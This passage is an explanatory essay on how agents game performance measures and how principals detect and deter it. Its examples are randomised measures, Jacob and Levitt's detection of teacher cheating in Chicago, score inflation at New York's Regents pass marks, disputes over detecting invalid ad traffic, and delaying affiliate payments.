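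Someone on an internet forum once suggested a similar lottery for the needle factory of Soviet legend, which could meet its plan by making whatever kind of needle suited the measure. Each period, the planners would pick at random whether to judge the factory by the number of needles, their total weight, or how closely their shape matched an ideal design. Another reader replied that this was almost the same as adding the three measures together, but with more noise. That is right for a factory director who doesn't mind risk, but one who could lose his job over a single bad result would be more reluctant to neglect any of the three. He could still meet all three with needles made of soft steel, because none of the measures covers the quality of the steel.

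A random draw works best on the agents least able to bear risk. A large traffic supplier can focus on the average payment from the shop's coin toss, so it has little reason to change what it does. A teacher will respond, but the authority has to pay her more to accept the job.

A random draw can still save money on measurement. The principal can check three parts of a twenty-part job instead of all of them. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) studies a principal who hires several people to gather information and pays them when their findings match someone else's. She assigns the tasks at random and tells each person only their own. Because they don't know how closely their tasks overlap with their colleagues' tasks, they don't know how likely the principal is to notice if they do no work. In the model, this lowers the cost of motivating them, and in the limit she loses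 no accuracy.

Randomness is less promising when the agent fakes results instead of neglecting part of the job. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) considers an agent who can manipulate how he appears on several tests, and finds that randomising their order never helps to deter him. The two findings are compatible because a coin toss gives the teacher a reason to teach the other subject, but doesn't stop someone who can easily fake both results from doing so.

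### Choosing the weights afterwards

The principal could also choose the formula after seeing the results. If she wants to save money, she will put the higher rate on the measure where the agent did worse. An agent who expects this has even more reason to balance his work, because the more he concentrates on one task, the less likely she is to reward it well. In an earlier version of their article, Ederer and colleagues showed that this approach does at least as well for the principal as the coin toss. It produces more even effort and exposes the agent to less risk.

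That is a surprisingly good result for a principal who is only trying to pay less. But the contract limits her to two formulas, both of which the agent knew in advance. A principal who could invent a new formula after seeing the results would be much harder to defend.

Manheim suggests similar limits. The principal could publish a list of measures in advance and decide afterwards only how much weight to give each, or which to leave out. If agents know that she may discard any measure that somebody has gamed, they have less reason to game it.

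### Learning what counts by neglecting things

An agent can often find out what the principal measures by neglecting something and seeing whether the principal notices. Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2020) call this *learning by shirking* in *Learning to Game the System*. A traffic supplier might send junk visitors through one of ten advertisements for a month. If the shop doesn't complain, the supplier has learned something about what the shop checks, and has probably been paid for the junk visitors as well.

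In their model, a worker is supposed to do two tasks in every period. The firm sees the overall output and one other measure. This measure responds more to one of the tasks, but at first neither the firm nor the worker knows which. A worker who does both tasks always passes. If he does only the task the measure responds to more, he passes with probability p, and if he does only the other one, the firm always catches him.

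The worker's first guess is right half the time, so his first attempt succeeds with probability p/2. If it succeeds, he knows which task he can neglect, and each later attempt succeeds with probability p. With p = 0.8 and monthly checks, the first attempt succeeds 40% of the time. If it does, he can expect to neglect the task for another five months, counting the month in which the firm catches him.

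Now suppose the firm has a 50% chance of replacing the measure at the end of each month. The new measure may respond to the other task, which would make what he has learned worthless. Half the time, the firm replaces the measure before he can use what he has learned. On average he can now neglect the task for only about 0.8 more months, which may not be worth the risk of the first attempt.

How often the firm should replace the measure depends on how much the two sides value their future together, because the main punishment is ending the relationship. If they value it a lot, the worker won't risk losing the job, and the firm never needs to replace the measure. If they value it very little, no replacement policy can make the worker do both tasks. In between, if new measures are cheap enough, the firm should replace the current one with the same probability at the end of every period.

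Changing measures with a constant probability avoids a problem with changing them often at first and rarely later. Frequent early changes would discourage neglect at the beginning, but a worker would have more to gain from learning the measure's weakness once changes became rare.

The advice changes if workers discover a measure's weakness simply by doing the job. Replacing a new measure at random is then wasteful, since few workers have had time to learn how to game it. Li and colleagues find that when most learning happens this way, the firm should keep each measure for a fixed time and then always replace it. Workers who discover the weakness early will game the measure until it is replaced.

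They think this second case fits American job-training centres in the 1980s. The centres learned to time their trainees' graduation dates to make their results look better, and the Department of Labor kept changing its rules about when to record whether a trainee had a job. At General Electric, peer ratings helped identify good managers for a few years, until employees learned to make sure everyone got a good rating. These examples resemble the model but don't test it, and nobody knows how the centres would have behaved if the rules had changed at random.

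Sometimes replacing the measure doesn't help, because one task matters more for the output and always will. The firm may then do better to tell the worker which task is critical and ask for only that one. It loses the value of the other task, but the worker no longer has anything to learn by shirking.

### Fairness, motivation and leaks

The most obvious objection to a random draw is that it pays people differently for the same work. In the coin-toss example, the more cautious teacher earns a bonus of about 124 if the coin picks her easier subject and 84 if it picks the other. Two identical teachers with separate coin tosses could therefore receive bonuses that differ by 40. A single toss for the whole district would pay identical teachers the same, but it would still favour those who find the chosen subject easier.

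Manheim considers this unfairness, and the resentment it causes, a real drawback of both random draws and weights chosen afterwards. He also thinks that public authorities have to meet a higher standard of fairness than private firms, which makes opacity harder to justify for schools and hospitals than for a shop buying traffic.

Yet hardly anyone thinks an exam is unfair because the questions are secret. Candidates know the syllabus, they usually all sit the same paper, and the person who sets it normally doesn't gain from any particular candidate's failure. Employees would probably object less to an opaque bonus scheme with these features than to one in which a manager reveals in December what counted toward that year's bonus.

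Uncertainty about the measure can also weaken motivation. Manheim points out that secret measures work only when people understand the goal. Students can study without knowing the exam questions, but they need to know which subject the exam covers. If the measure is chosen afterwards, nobody can use it for feedback during the year.

The experimental evidence is more encouraging, although it concerns schemes that were complicated, not secret. *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality* (Abeler, Huffman and Raymond, 2025) reports field and laboratory experiments in which workers failed to take some features of a complex pay scheme into account. As a result, they put in more effort than was in their own interest, which made the outcome more efficient. Even a little opacity could change their behaviour a lot. But these workers misunderstood their scheme, whereas the teacher in the coin-toss example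 understands it perfectly. A principal who relies on misunderstanding can't be sure that it will last or that it will always lead to more work.

Secret measures also leak, because people infer what the principal measured from who got the bonus, and they talk to each other. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) cites a study of Uber drivers who used online forums to work out how to game the company's system. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept updating the system to close them. Manheim concludes that secret measures work best when the principal changes them after each use, as exam boards do.

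### Who watches the person who chooses

Someone who picks the measure after the work is done can pick one that favours a friend. Manheim warns that managers who can apply measures selectively may use them to justify decisions already made for other reasons. Managers whose superiors judge them by the same results also have a reason to tell their staff in advance what will be measured.

A random draw removes this discretion only if people believe it was random. *Dynamic Reward Design* (2025) finds that random schemes can improve on predictable ones, but points out that the agent can't easily check whether the principal made the draw as promised. A school authority could make the draw easy to check by announcing in September that the last digit of a particular national lottery draw in June will decide which test counts. Manheim also suggests having an uninvolved third party make the choice.

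The result about choosing afterwards is somewhat reassuring here, because an agent who suspects that the principal will secretly pick the cheaper formula still has a good reason to balance his work. But the result covers only a principal who cheats to save money. An agent who expects her to favour her friends would gain more from befriending her than from balancing his work.

Cofone and Strandburg think institutions far too often use the danger of gaming as an excuse for secrecy. They write about computerised decisions, such as those on loans, jobs and school places. New York City, for example, doesn't tell parents exactly how its admissions lottery assigns children to schools, and officials say this is partly to stop parents gaming it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that the people who run such systems are themselves agents of the public, and that secrecy can hide their bias or carelessness.

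They give four conditions that must all hold before disclosing something seriously increases the risk of gaming:

1. The measure is a loose enough stand-in for the goal to leave room for gaming.
2. The disclosure concerns something that people can change about themselves or their results.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
4. Changing it improves their result without making them any more deserving.

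Publishing next year's exam questions would meet all four conditions, but publishing the syllabus normally fails the fourth, because a pupil who responds by learning it has done what the school wanted.

Even when all four conditions hold, the principal can show the sensitive details to an auditor instead of the public. Cofone and Strandburg would also have decision-makers publish how often their decisions are wrong, and for which groups, because this hardly helps anyone game the system. They would require a decision-maker whose errors fall much more heavily on one group to justify the difference or disclose more. A school authority could likewise publish the syllabus, the list of possible tests and the rule for choosing between them, and let an outside auditor check the questions and the draw.

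## Detecting gaming in the data

Gaming a measure usually changes more than the number that determines the agent's pay. A teacher who changes pupils' wrong answers to right ones raises their scores, but also leaves a pattern of answers that the pupils would have been unlikely to produce themselves. A principal who keeps the detailed records as well as the totals can look for such patterns.

This works best against fabrication. When a teacher legally coaches pupils for a familiar test, the pupils' answer sheets look much like anyone else's, and an audit test is a better way to detect the coaching.

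### Score jumps that vanish the next year

Chicago's pupils took a multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, every May. School staff then "cleaned" the answer sheets, rubbing out stray marks and darkening faint ones, before sending them to the district's central office. Jacob and Levitt's *Rotten Apples* (2003) looked for staff who had also changed some of the answers. Its data included every answer from pupils in grades three to seven between 1993 and 2000, covering more than 40,000 classes, counting each year separately.

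Their first sign of cheating is a jump in scores that doesn't last. If a teacher corrects the answer sheets, the class does very well this year, then badly the next year, because the pupils never learned what their scores implied. A good teacher's pupils keep at least part of what they gained. Jacob and Levitt ranked every class from 0 to 1 by its average gain this year, and again by the same pupils' gain the year after, and calculated

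score sign = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.10 the next gets 0.90 + 0.81 = 1.71, while one that ranks at 0.95 and then at an ordinary 0.50 gets 1.15.

The second sign is an unlikely set of answers. Jacob and Levitt first estimated how likely each pupil was to give each answer, based on things like past scores. They then ranked the classes on four measures:

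- how improbable the class's most unusual block of identical answers is
- how similar the pupils' answers are across the whole test
- whether the similarity is concentrated in a few questions
- whether pupils get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with other pupils who have the same total

It is suspicious when fifteen weak pupils all get the last five questions right, but not when ten bright pupils all get the first five right, because the first questions are usually easy.

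Suspicious answers and score jumps that later vanish can each occur by chance, so the method depends on how often they occur together. Among classes whose answers aren't especially suspicious, the two signs are nearly unrelated. Among the few percent of classes with the most suspicious answers, the rate of vanishing score jumps rises sharply. Jacob and Levitt attribute the excess to cheating.

Suppose 1,000 classes take a test. Fifty are in the top 5% for suspicious answers, and 50 are in the top 5% for score jumps that later vanish. If the two signs were unrelated, two or three classes would be in both groups. If 13 are, chance doesn't explain ten or eleven of them, so about 1% of all classes probably cheated. This estimates how common cheating is but doesn't identify which of the 13 classes cheated.

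In Chicago, the estimate for any one test was between 1.1% and 2.1% of classes, depending on where Jacob and Levitt set the cutoffs. Each class took four tests a year, one in reading and three in maths, and between 3.4% and 5.6% cheated on at least one of them. Jacob and Levitt summarise this as at least 4% to 5% of classes a year. (The working paper put it at 3% to 5%, according to NBER's *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?* (2003).)

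The estimate would be too high if honest classes with very odd answers also tended to have odd scores. If a teacher spent months on fractions, the class might do unusually well on a few questions. But the questions on which suspicious classes agreed most were no more likely than usual to test the same skill. When Jacob and Levitt shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating. Classes that looked suspicious on three of the tests were more than 50 times as likely to look suspicious on the fourth as classes that looked suspicious on none of the three.

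The estimate is more likely to be too low. Jacob and Levitt tested their method by altering real answer sheets. When they corrected three consecutive answers for a quarter of the class, the method detected the changes 4% of the time. When they corrected six answers for half the class, it detected them just under 60% of the time, or 34% if they scattered the changes. Test scores vary so much from year to year that a weak class with a little illicit help still looks normal. Jacob and Levitt also ignored classes where somebody had apparently filled in all the blanks at the end with the same letter, since a teacher could defend this as good exam technique.

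False alarms were rare in these simulations. If good teaching raised half the class's scores by six questions, the method labelled the teacher a cheat only 2% of the time.

The results also suggest where a school authority should look for cheating. In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few pupils reached the national norm in reading, and soon afterwards stopped promoting pupils who scored below a minimum. Cheating rose in weak classes but not in strong ones, which had little to fear from either policy. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less likely in classes that mixed two grades, presumably because the grades took different tests and the teacher would have needed two sets of answers.

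### Testing the suspects again

In spring 2002, Arne Duncan, who ran Chicago's schools and had read this research, let Jacob and Levitt help choose which classes the district would retest. The district already retested about 100 classes a year, but Jacob and Levitt knew of only one time in a decade that it had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test.

In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) could not use their full method to choose classes for retesting because the next year's scores did not exist yet, so they relied on the current year's gains and answers. The district had money for at most 120 retests and carried out 117. It included some classes that nobody suspected as a comparison group, which meant that some suspected classes were not retested.

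Specially trained staff gave the retest three or four weeks after the original, using a different version of the test, and guarded the answer sheets closely. Scores in the table are in points, and a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

| Why the class was chosen | Classes | Gain in reading before the retest | Change on retest, reading | Change on retest, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers, large gain | 51 | 28.8 | −16.2 | −10.7 |
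| Suspicious answers, no large gain | 21 | 16.6 | −8.8 | −10.5 |
| Anonymous tip | 4 | 26.2 | −6.8 | Not retested |
| Large gain, normal answers | 17 | 20.6 | +0.5 | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | 24 | 14.5 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) |

In reading, the main suspects lost more than a year's progress within a few weeks. The second group probably contained bad teachers who had cheated to hide how little their pupils had learned. With the effect of cheating removed, those pupils had gained only 7.8 points in reading over the year, about half the normal amount.

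The staff told pupils that the retest wouldn't affect them, so some may not have tried very hard. But they told every group this, and the classes with large gains and normal answers did slightly better in reading the second time. An authority that retested only the suspected classes couldn't have ruled out low effort, or been as confident that those 17 teachers deserved credit for their results.

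The maths results are less clear. The most suspect classes still had above-average gains after the retest, so some of their apparent progress was real. Jacob and Levitt think this is because they selected these classes partly for large gains and, without the following year's scores, inevitably included some good teachers.

The district investigated the 29 classes whose scores had fallen by more than a grade level on average. It checked the answer sheets for erasures and visited the schools. According to Jacob and Levitt's 2003 article, it then started disciplinary action against some teachers, principals and other staff. In at least two schools, the evidence suggested that administrators had organised the cheating.

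Of the four answer measures, getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong best predicted losses on the retests. Classes in the top 1% on this measure lost about 10 points more than other retested classes. Identical blocks of answers are what a person looking through the sheets would notice first, but they predicted a loss of only about 3 points, which could be chance.

### A spike at the pass mark

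When a reward or punishment depends on a cutoff, a principal can detect manipulation with much less information, because she needs only the number of agents at each score. If someone is moving results over the cutoff, there will be too few just below it and too many at or just above it, like the ambulance calls that clustered at almost exactly eight minutes.

New York's high-school exit exams, the Regents Examinations, had pass marks of 55 and 65 out of 100. Until 2012, teachers marked their own school's papers and had to mark maths and science papers again if they scored between 60 and 64. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) examined 1.6 million of these exams from New York City.

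To estimate what the scores would have been without manipulation, they fitted a smooth curve to the number of papers at each score, leaving out the scores around the pass marks. They then compared the curve with the real numbers:

inflated papers = ½ × (papers missing below the mark + extra papers at or just above it)

The two numbers in brackets should be equal, because every paper missing from below has moved above. Both contain some error, so their average is more reliable than either.

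Suppose 8,000 pupils take an exam, and the curve predicts 200 papers at every score from 60 to 65. The actual counts are 100 at each score from 60 to 64, and 700 at 65. There are 500 papers missing below 65 and 500 extra at 65, so teachers inflated about 500 papers. This is 6% of all papers, and 42% of the 1,200 that should have scored from 60 to 65.

These made-up numbers are close to the real ones. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers inflated the scores on about 5.7% of papers in the main subjects, and on 44% of the papers close to a pass mark. This happened in every sizeable group of schools.

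Teachers mostly corrected marking mistakes that would have failed a pupil, and they stopped as soon as the pupil passed, which weakens any defence that they were only correcting mistakes. In English, one extra point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, so a pupil on 61 needed one change to pass and a pupil on 60 needed two. The papers missing from just below the pass mark were mostly those that needed only one change. Tests for younger pupils in the same city, which the state marked centrally, had no spike.

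The spike can't show which papers teachers inflated. In the example, 200 of the 700 pupils with a score of 65 earned it, and nothing in their results distinguishes them from the other 500.

It also doesn't show why teachers inflated scores. Pressure on schools doesn't explain it, since teachers inflated scores at least as often before the city and federal governments began judging schools by them. In an experiment that offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for better results, teachers inflated 41% of papers near the pass marks in schools with the offer and 44% in schools without it. Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers probably just wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. Weaker incentives would therefore have done little to stop them.

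In early 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported on the spike, which state officials had known about for some time. That May the state told schools to stop re-marking papers that had narrowly failed. The share of inflated papers near the 65 mark fell from 62–73% in June 2010 to 13–17% a year later. In 2012 some schools tried having their papers marked elsewhere by teachers from other schools, and inflation there fell to almost nothing. It stayed at about 12% in the schools that hadn't switched, then disappeared there too when the whole city adopted central marking in 2013.

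Ending the practice had mixed effects on pupils. Dee and colleagues compared pupils who scored near the pass mark with those who scored safely above it, before and after the reforms. They estimate that an inflated score raised the chance of graduating from high school by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, probably because pupils who failed and whose scores were not inflated had to study the basics again. The second estimate is much less certain than the first, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The draft that Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) circulated under the same title reported larger effects, of 21.9 points for graduating and 11.0 for meeting the requirements of the advanced diploma.

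About half of the pupils who failed because of the reforms retook the exam, passed and graduated with an ordinary diploma. About one in six didn't graduate but would have with an inflated score. Accurate scores help an authority find out what pupils have learned, but it should decide what will happen to such pupils before it starts enforcing the pass mark.

### Finding fake visitors

A shop looking for fake visitors has far more data than a school, but it knows much less about each visitor. The simplest filter checks each visitor against a list. Many programs that read websites, such as those used by search engines, identify themselves when they request a page, and the advertising industry keeps a list of their names. It keeps another list of internet addresses that belong to data centres.

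The Media Rating Council, which accredits companies that measure advertising, uses the term *general invalid traffic* for visits that such routine checks can find. *Sophisticated invalid traffic* includes programs that pose as people, and finding it requires looking at several details together. For example, a thousand visitors might all appear to use different phones but scroll at exactly the same speed. A program can imitate any one of these details, but imitating all of them at once is harder, especially on a hijacked device in a real home.

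The shop can also check what visitors do after they click. Suppose one click in a hundred normally leads to a sale, and a supplier has sent 300 clicks without a sale. If the clicks were as good as usual, the chance of seeing no sales would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. After 1,000 clicks, it would be less than one in 20,000. After only 100 clicks, it would be 37%, so the shop couldn't conclude anything.

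A supplier who fails this test may have sent real people who weren't interested, but the shop probably doesn't want those visitors either. The test won't detect an affiliate who claims credit for other people's sales, because the visitors he claims do buy plenty.

### What the verification companies missed

Most advertisers leave this work to verification companies, which can miss even simple misreporting. For example, from May 2021 to March 2022, Gannett, the publisher of USA Today and hundreds of local papers, told advertisers that their ads were on one of its websites when they were on another. A reader of indystar.com might count as a reader of usatoday.com.

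Braedon Vickers, an independent researcher, worked this out from the code on Gannett's pages. According to Marketing Dive, neither the advertising exchanges nor the industry's watchdogs had noticed. The Hill's *Gannett provided inaccurate information to advertisers for nine months* reported that Gannett called it a human error and said it had discovered and corrected the mistake itself.

Gannett also said that its auctions still included some information, such as page addresses, that would have revealed the true website, according to MediaPost's *Gannett Spoofed Advertisers For 9 Months, Researchers Say*. Adalytics' *Marketers & ad tech companies should regularly audit log files* describes thousands of cases in which the page address was wrong too. In either case, anyone could have found the problem by comparing a sample of the records with the pages. Some pages carried the name of another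 local paper instead of USA Today, which fits a mistake better than a plan to charge more, but the records don't show what Gannett intended.

Adalytics, which analyses where companies' advertisements appear, made a broader accusation in March 2025 in *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. The report used several years of records from three bots that visit websites for harmless purposes, such as research and security. Thousands of brands had advertisements served to these bots, and may have paid for them. One of the brands was the US Navy, whose advertisements contained code referring to a service for avoiding such visitors.

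The records came entirely from bots, so Adalytics could check how often a verification company mistook one for a person. Integral Ad Science labelled as human 17% of visits by bots that identified themselves as bots, and 77% of visits by those that didn't. Sometimes it recognised a bot correctly and the bot still received an advertisement. PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals* reported that Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, compared a bot that identifies itself to "a person-shaped sock puppet that is holding up a sign".

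DoubleVerify (2025), another verification company, replied that Adalytics had confused showing an advertisement with charging for it. Companies can filter out automated traffic before the auction or remove it from the bill afterwards, and industry standards accept both. DoubleVerify said that less than 0.3% of impressions involved general invalid traffic that it couldn't filter in advance, and that it removed these from the billable count.

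DoubleVerify also pointed out that more than 90% of the examples came from URLScan, a security tool that doesn't identify itself as a bot by default. That undermines the claim that most of these programs openly identified themselves. But DoubleVerify's statement that it had caught every "eligible" impression covers only those for which it still had full data, and more than half of the 115 examples had no trace of its software.

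The dispute over money is harder to resolve. Adalytics says that clients' invoices and records suggested they had paid for such impressions, while DoubleVerify says that its process prevents this. Both companies sell services to advertisers and benefit if the other looks unreliable. An advertiser can check by asking for a record of the impressions behind an invoice and counting how many went to programs on the industry's list.

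In November 2026, Google announced a report that shows advertisers how much money its invalid traffic filters have saved them and how much it has credited back (Sharma, 2026, *We’re introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*). Google says it doesn't charge for invalid traffic, and that it credits advertisers for invalid traffic it detects later "where appropriate and possible". It also says it has reduced advertisers' exposure to fake sales leads by an average of 30% so far in 2026.

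Google Ads' new report on invalid traffic covers only what Google caught. If the reported savings double, fraud may have doubled, or Google may have become twice as good at finding it. Dobler (2026), in *Google Ads macht ungültigen Traffic in einer Karte sichtbar*, notes that the figures come from Google and that advertisers have 60 days to request a review. A shop that waits a month to see which visitors buy something has about a month left to request one.

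Rijo (2026) reports in *Google Ads filters miss fake leads* that most screening happens after the advertisement has appeared, so programs can still fill in a company's contact forms. The company may get a credit for the click, but its sales staff will still have called people who don't exist. Google therefore wants advertisers to check email addresses themselves.

### How often a flag is right

Suppose the shop has 50 honest suppliers and drops any that sends 300 clicks without a sale. Each has a 5% chance of doing so through bad luck, so the shop will probably drop two or three of them. Even with a much better check, many of the agents it flags can be honest if few agents cheat.

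Take a check that catches 80% of cheats and flags only 1% of honest agents. If an authority uses it on 10,000 agents, the results depend on how many of them cheat:

| Share who cheat | Cheats flagged | Honest agents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 95 | 81% |
| 1% | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 100 | 7% |

In general, if p is the share who cheat, s the share of cheats the check catches and f the share of honest agents it flags, then

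share of flags that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The check is equally good in every row. Most of the accused can still be innocent even if the check is wrong about only 1% of honest teachers, because when cheats are rare, that 1% outnumbers them.

In Chicago, between 1% and 2% of classes cheated on any one test, so this matters in practice. In the earlier example of 1,000 classes, about ten of the 13 that showed both signs had cheated. That is accurate enough for estimating how common cheating is, but firing all 13 teachers would mean firing two or three innocent ones.

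One remedy is a stricter cutoff. If it catches only half of the cheats but flags just 0.1% of honest agents, then 83% of flagged agents are cheats, even when only 1% of all agents cheat. However, the authority then misses 50 cheats out of 100 instead of 20. The better cutoff depends on how the authority uses the flags. A loose one makes sense for deciding whom to retest, because an honest class loses at most a morning.

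Another remedy is to check where cheating is more likely, such as in weak schools at risk of closure. This raises p and makes each flag more reliable. But an authority that checks only those places will miss cheating elsewhere and may come to believe there is none.

### What to look for after a flag

A second check helps most if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Suppose 1% of agents cheat, and the first check flags 80 cheats and 99 honest agents. The authority then runs another, equally accurate check on everyone flagged. If the two checks make mistakes for unrelated reasons, the second flags 64 of the cheats and only one of the honest agents, so 98% of the accusations are right. But if half of the honest agents fail again for the same reason as before, it flags about 50 of them, and only 56% of the accusations are right. Running a similar statistical test on the same answer sheets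 is therefore much less useful than a retest.

Chicago's retest came close to being an independent check. In reading, more than 80% of the classes most suspected of cheating lost over seven points, while none of the 17 classes with large gains but normal answer patterns did. An authority that can't afford retests could look for erasures. At Stratfield, an award-winning primary school in Connecticut, the company that marked the 1996 test found up to five times as many erasures as in other schools in the district, and 89% of them changed a wrong answer to a right one. The pupils then scored significantly lower on a retest.

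The authority should also find out who had access to the answer sheets, since someone other than the teacher may have changed them. It should ask the school for an explanation too, because a flagged class might have had a new teacher that year or a bad test day the year before.

A shop can do something similar with a traffic supplier it suspects. It can ask where the visitors came from and check the answer against the log. It can also ask the supplier to send the next few hundred visitors to a page that nobody else links to, where their behavior is easy to see. It should save the log before asking, because logs often don't last and a supplier who is cheating will stop once he knows someone is looking.

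Complaints from colleagues may also turn up cases that the data miss. In Chicago, anonymous tips pointed to four classes that the statistical method would not have selected, and their scores fell more on the retest than those of the randomly chosen classes, though four classes are too few to prove much. Randomly checking some agents that nobody has flagged is also worthwhile, because it lets the authority estimate how many cheats it is missing, which it cannot do by checking only suspects.

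### When agents know how the check works

Once agents know about a check, they can change their behavior to avoid it. DoubleVerify says that when it exposed a network of fraudulent white-noise apps, each taking at least $225,000 a month from advertisers, the operators changed their methods overnight. A public list of robots' names can detect only programs that report their real names.

Teachers can easily evade a check for a spike in scores at the pass mark by raising failing papers to 66, 68 or 71 instead of stopping at 65. New York's teachers did not do this, presumably because nobody had ever objected. Central marking is much harder to evade because the people with a reason to help a pupil no longer mark the paper.

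A teacher in Chicago who had read about the method could stop changing blocks of answers and correct only the easiest questions her pupils got wrong, which would look like good teaching. But her pupils would still do badly on a retest, and also the next year unless their next teacher cheated too. To avoid both, she would have to teach them the material or change so few answers that their scores hardly rose.

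The authority can therefore be fairly open about the retest but keep quiet about how it selects classes. Preventing cheating may be cheaper than either selecting classes or retesting them. Jacob and Levitt think the ordinary precautions already used in American college entrance exams would make the kind of cheating they studied much rarer.

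## Withholding pay, punishing and rewriting the contract

Catching a cheat achieves little if he already has his money and can start again under another name. Many traffic suppliers are in this position, because merchants know them only by an email address and a bank account. Edelman's *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* reports that merchants who caught an affiliate cheating in 2008 usually expelled him, withheld his earnings for that month, and wrote off whatever they had paid him before. An affiliate therefore had almost nothing to lose by cheating.

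Edelman proposed paying affiliates later. A merchant with a 50% chance of catching a cheating affiliate within one month might have an 80% chance within three, and would also be holding more of the affiliate's money when it caught him.

### Paying late

Suppose faking a week's traffic costs a supplier $200 and earns him $1,000. The shop has a 20% chance of catching him each week, and if it catches him, it keeps any money it hasn't yet paid him. If the shop delays payment by n weeks, the chance that he collects is 0.8ⁿ.

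| Delay | Chance of collecting | Expected pay | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 80% | $800 | $600 |
| 4 weeks | 41% | $410 | $210 |
| 7 weeks | 21% | $210 | $10 |
| 8 weeks | 17% | $168 | −$32 |

Deterring cheaper fraud requires a longer delay in payment. The cookie-stuffer who spent $1,000 to collect $10,000 in commissions would still make a small profit with a ten-week delay, and would lose money only if the delay were eleven weeks or more. Edelman acknowledges that cheats with unusually high margins are hard to deter this way.

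The table also assumes that the shop is as likely to catch the supplier in the eighth week as in the first. Edelman's figures suggest that the chance falls over time, since a steady 50% a month would catch 87.5% of cheats in three months, not 80%. Those who get through the first month are probably better at hiding. Waiting longer doesn't help if the shop has no way of detecting the trick.

The delay also costs honest suppliers money. One who spends $900 a week on real advertising to earn $1,000 will be $7,200 out of pocket after eight weeks. If he borrows that money at 20% a year, the interest is about $28 a week. The shop can make up for this with a 3% bonus, which is worth $30 a week to him. It is worth only about $5 to the cheat, who will probably never collect it, so faking still loses money.

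In *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears*, Edelman (2009) estimated that a leading affiliate network could have eliminated 71% of its fraud by delaying payment, without lowering its profit. The delay would have been two to four months, according to Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud*. Edelman calculated the 71% figure rather than measuring it in a trial.

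Payment terms varied in 2008, which suggests that merchants had room to experiment. Amazon paid its affiliates about 60 days after the end of each month, while LinkShare paid weekly. Several networks paid their largest affiliates soonest, such as those earning more than $1,000 or $5,000 a week. Edelman would also pay some affiliates faster, but he would choose the ones the merchant trusts. A large income is a poor reason for trust, since eBay's two highest-paid affiliates were both stuffing cookies.

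### When honest suppliers lose their pay

A delay becomes much more expensive for honest suppliers if the shop makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly accuses an honest supplier in 1% of weeks. With a one-week delay, he loses 1% of his pay on average. With eight weeks, he loses 7.7%, or $77 a week, which is most of his $100 profit. A shop that wants to hold money longer therefore needs a more accurate check.

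*An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, by Min Chen, Subodha Kumar and Abhishek Ray, reaches a related conclusion about advertising networks. In their model, a network chooses how strict its fraud filter is and how much it pays publishers. According to George Mason University's (2026) account of the research, the network may do better to pay more when it tightens the filter. Lower pay would make fraud less attractive, but a stricter filter also rejects more honest traffic, and honest publishers may leave.

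Chen and his co-authors also find that removing dishonest publishers does not always reduce fraud. When there are fewer of them, the network relaxes its filter and raises its payments, so those who remain commit more fraud. Principals who alternate between tight and loose contracts make a similar mistake.

Google's AdSense programme, which pays websites for carrying advertisements, uses forfeiture on a large scale. When Google closes an account for invalid traffic, it holds the money for 30 days and may then pay out the part it hasn't found to be invalid. It decides what is invalid at its "sole discretion". The publisher can appeal against the closure, but Google's *Deductions from earnings FAQs* describes deductions as final. Deductions usually concern traffic from the past 60 to 90 days, and can include traffic that Google has already paid for.

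Google won't tell a publisher which visits it rejected, because the details would help cheats evade its filters. That is a fair reason, but it means an honest publisher who bought visitors from a bad reseller can't tell which reseller to drop.

In a lawsuit filed in 2014, some publishers alleged that Google kept all the unpaid earnings of accounts it closed, including money from valid clicks. Google denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $11 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Settles Lawsuit Alleging it Unfairly Kept AdSense Earnings*. The settlement covered accounts closed between May 2010 and May 2018, according to Hagens Berman's *Notice of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (2018). MediaPost's *Google's $11 Million AdSense Settlement Gains Final Approval* reported that about $8 million was to go to publishers.

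Before the lawsuit, an anonymous post claimed that Google waited until just before payday to close accounts so that it could keep more money. A Google engineer pointed out inconsistencies in the post, and it may well have been invented. But any principal who keeps forfeited money has an incentive to delay in this way. The simplest remedy is to give the money to someone else, and Google now says it refunds the affected advertisers where it can.

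Rijo (2026), in *Invalid traffic can wipe out unpaid Google ad revenue, MonetizeMore warns*, reports a warning from the head of MonetizeMore that a publisher can lose all its unpaid revenue "overnight". MonetizeMore sells software for detecting invalid traffic. Google's written rules are milder, but under them a publisher only "may" be eligible for a final payment.

### Paying less for suspicious results

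Delaying pay works only if the principal eventually catches agents who cheat. Clausen (2011), in *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals*, asks how the principal should pay when she may never find out whether a result was genuine. He concludes that she should pay more for better results and less for more suspicious ones, and be lenient about bad results that the agent could have hidden.

His simplest example has three possible results, A, B and C. For the shop, A could mean that a supplier's advertisement attracted nobody. B could mean visitors who look real but whom a program could imitate, and C visitors whom nobody could imitate, such as people the shop has dealt with before. A supplier who does nothing always gets A. One who works is equally likely to get A, B or C. A supplier can also replace an A with a fake B at no cost.

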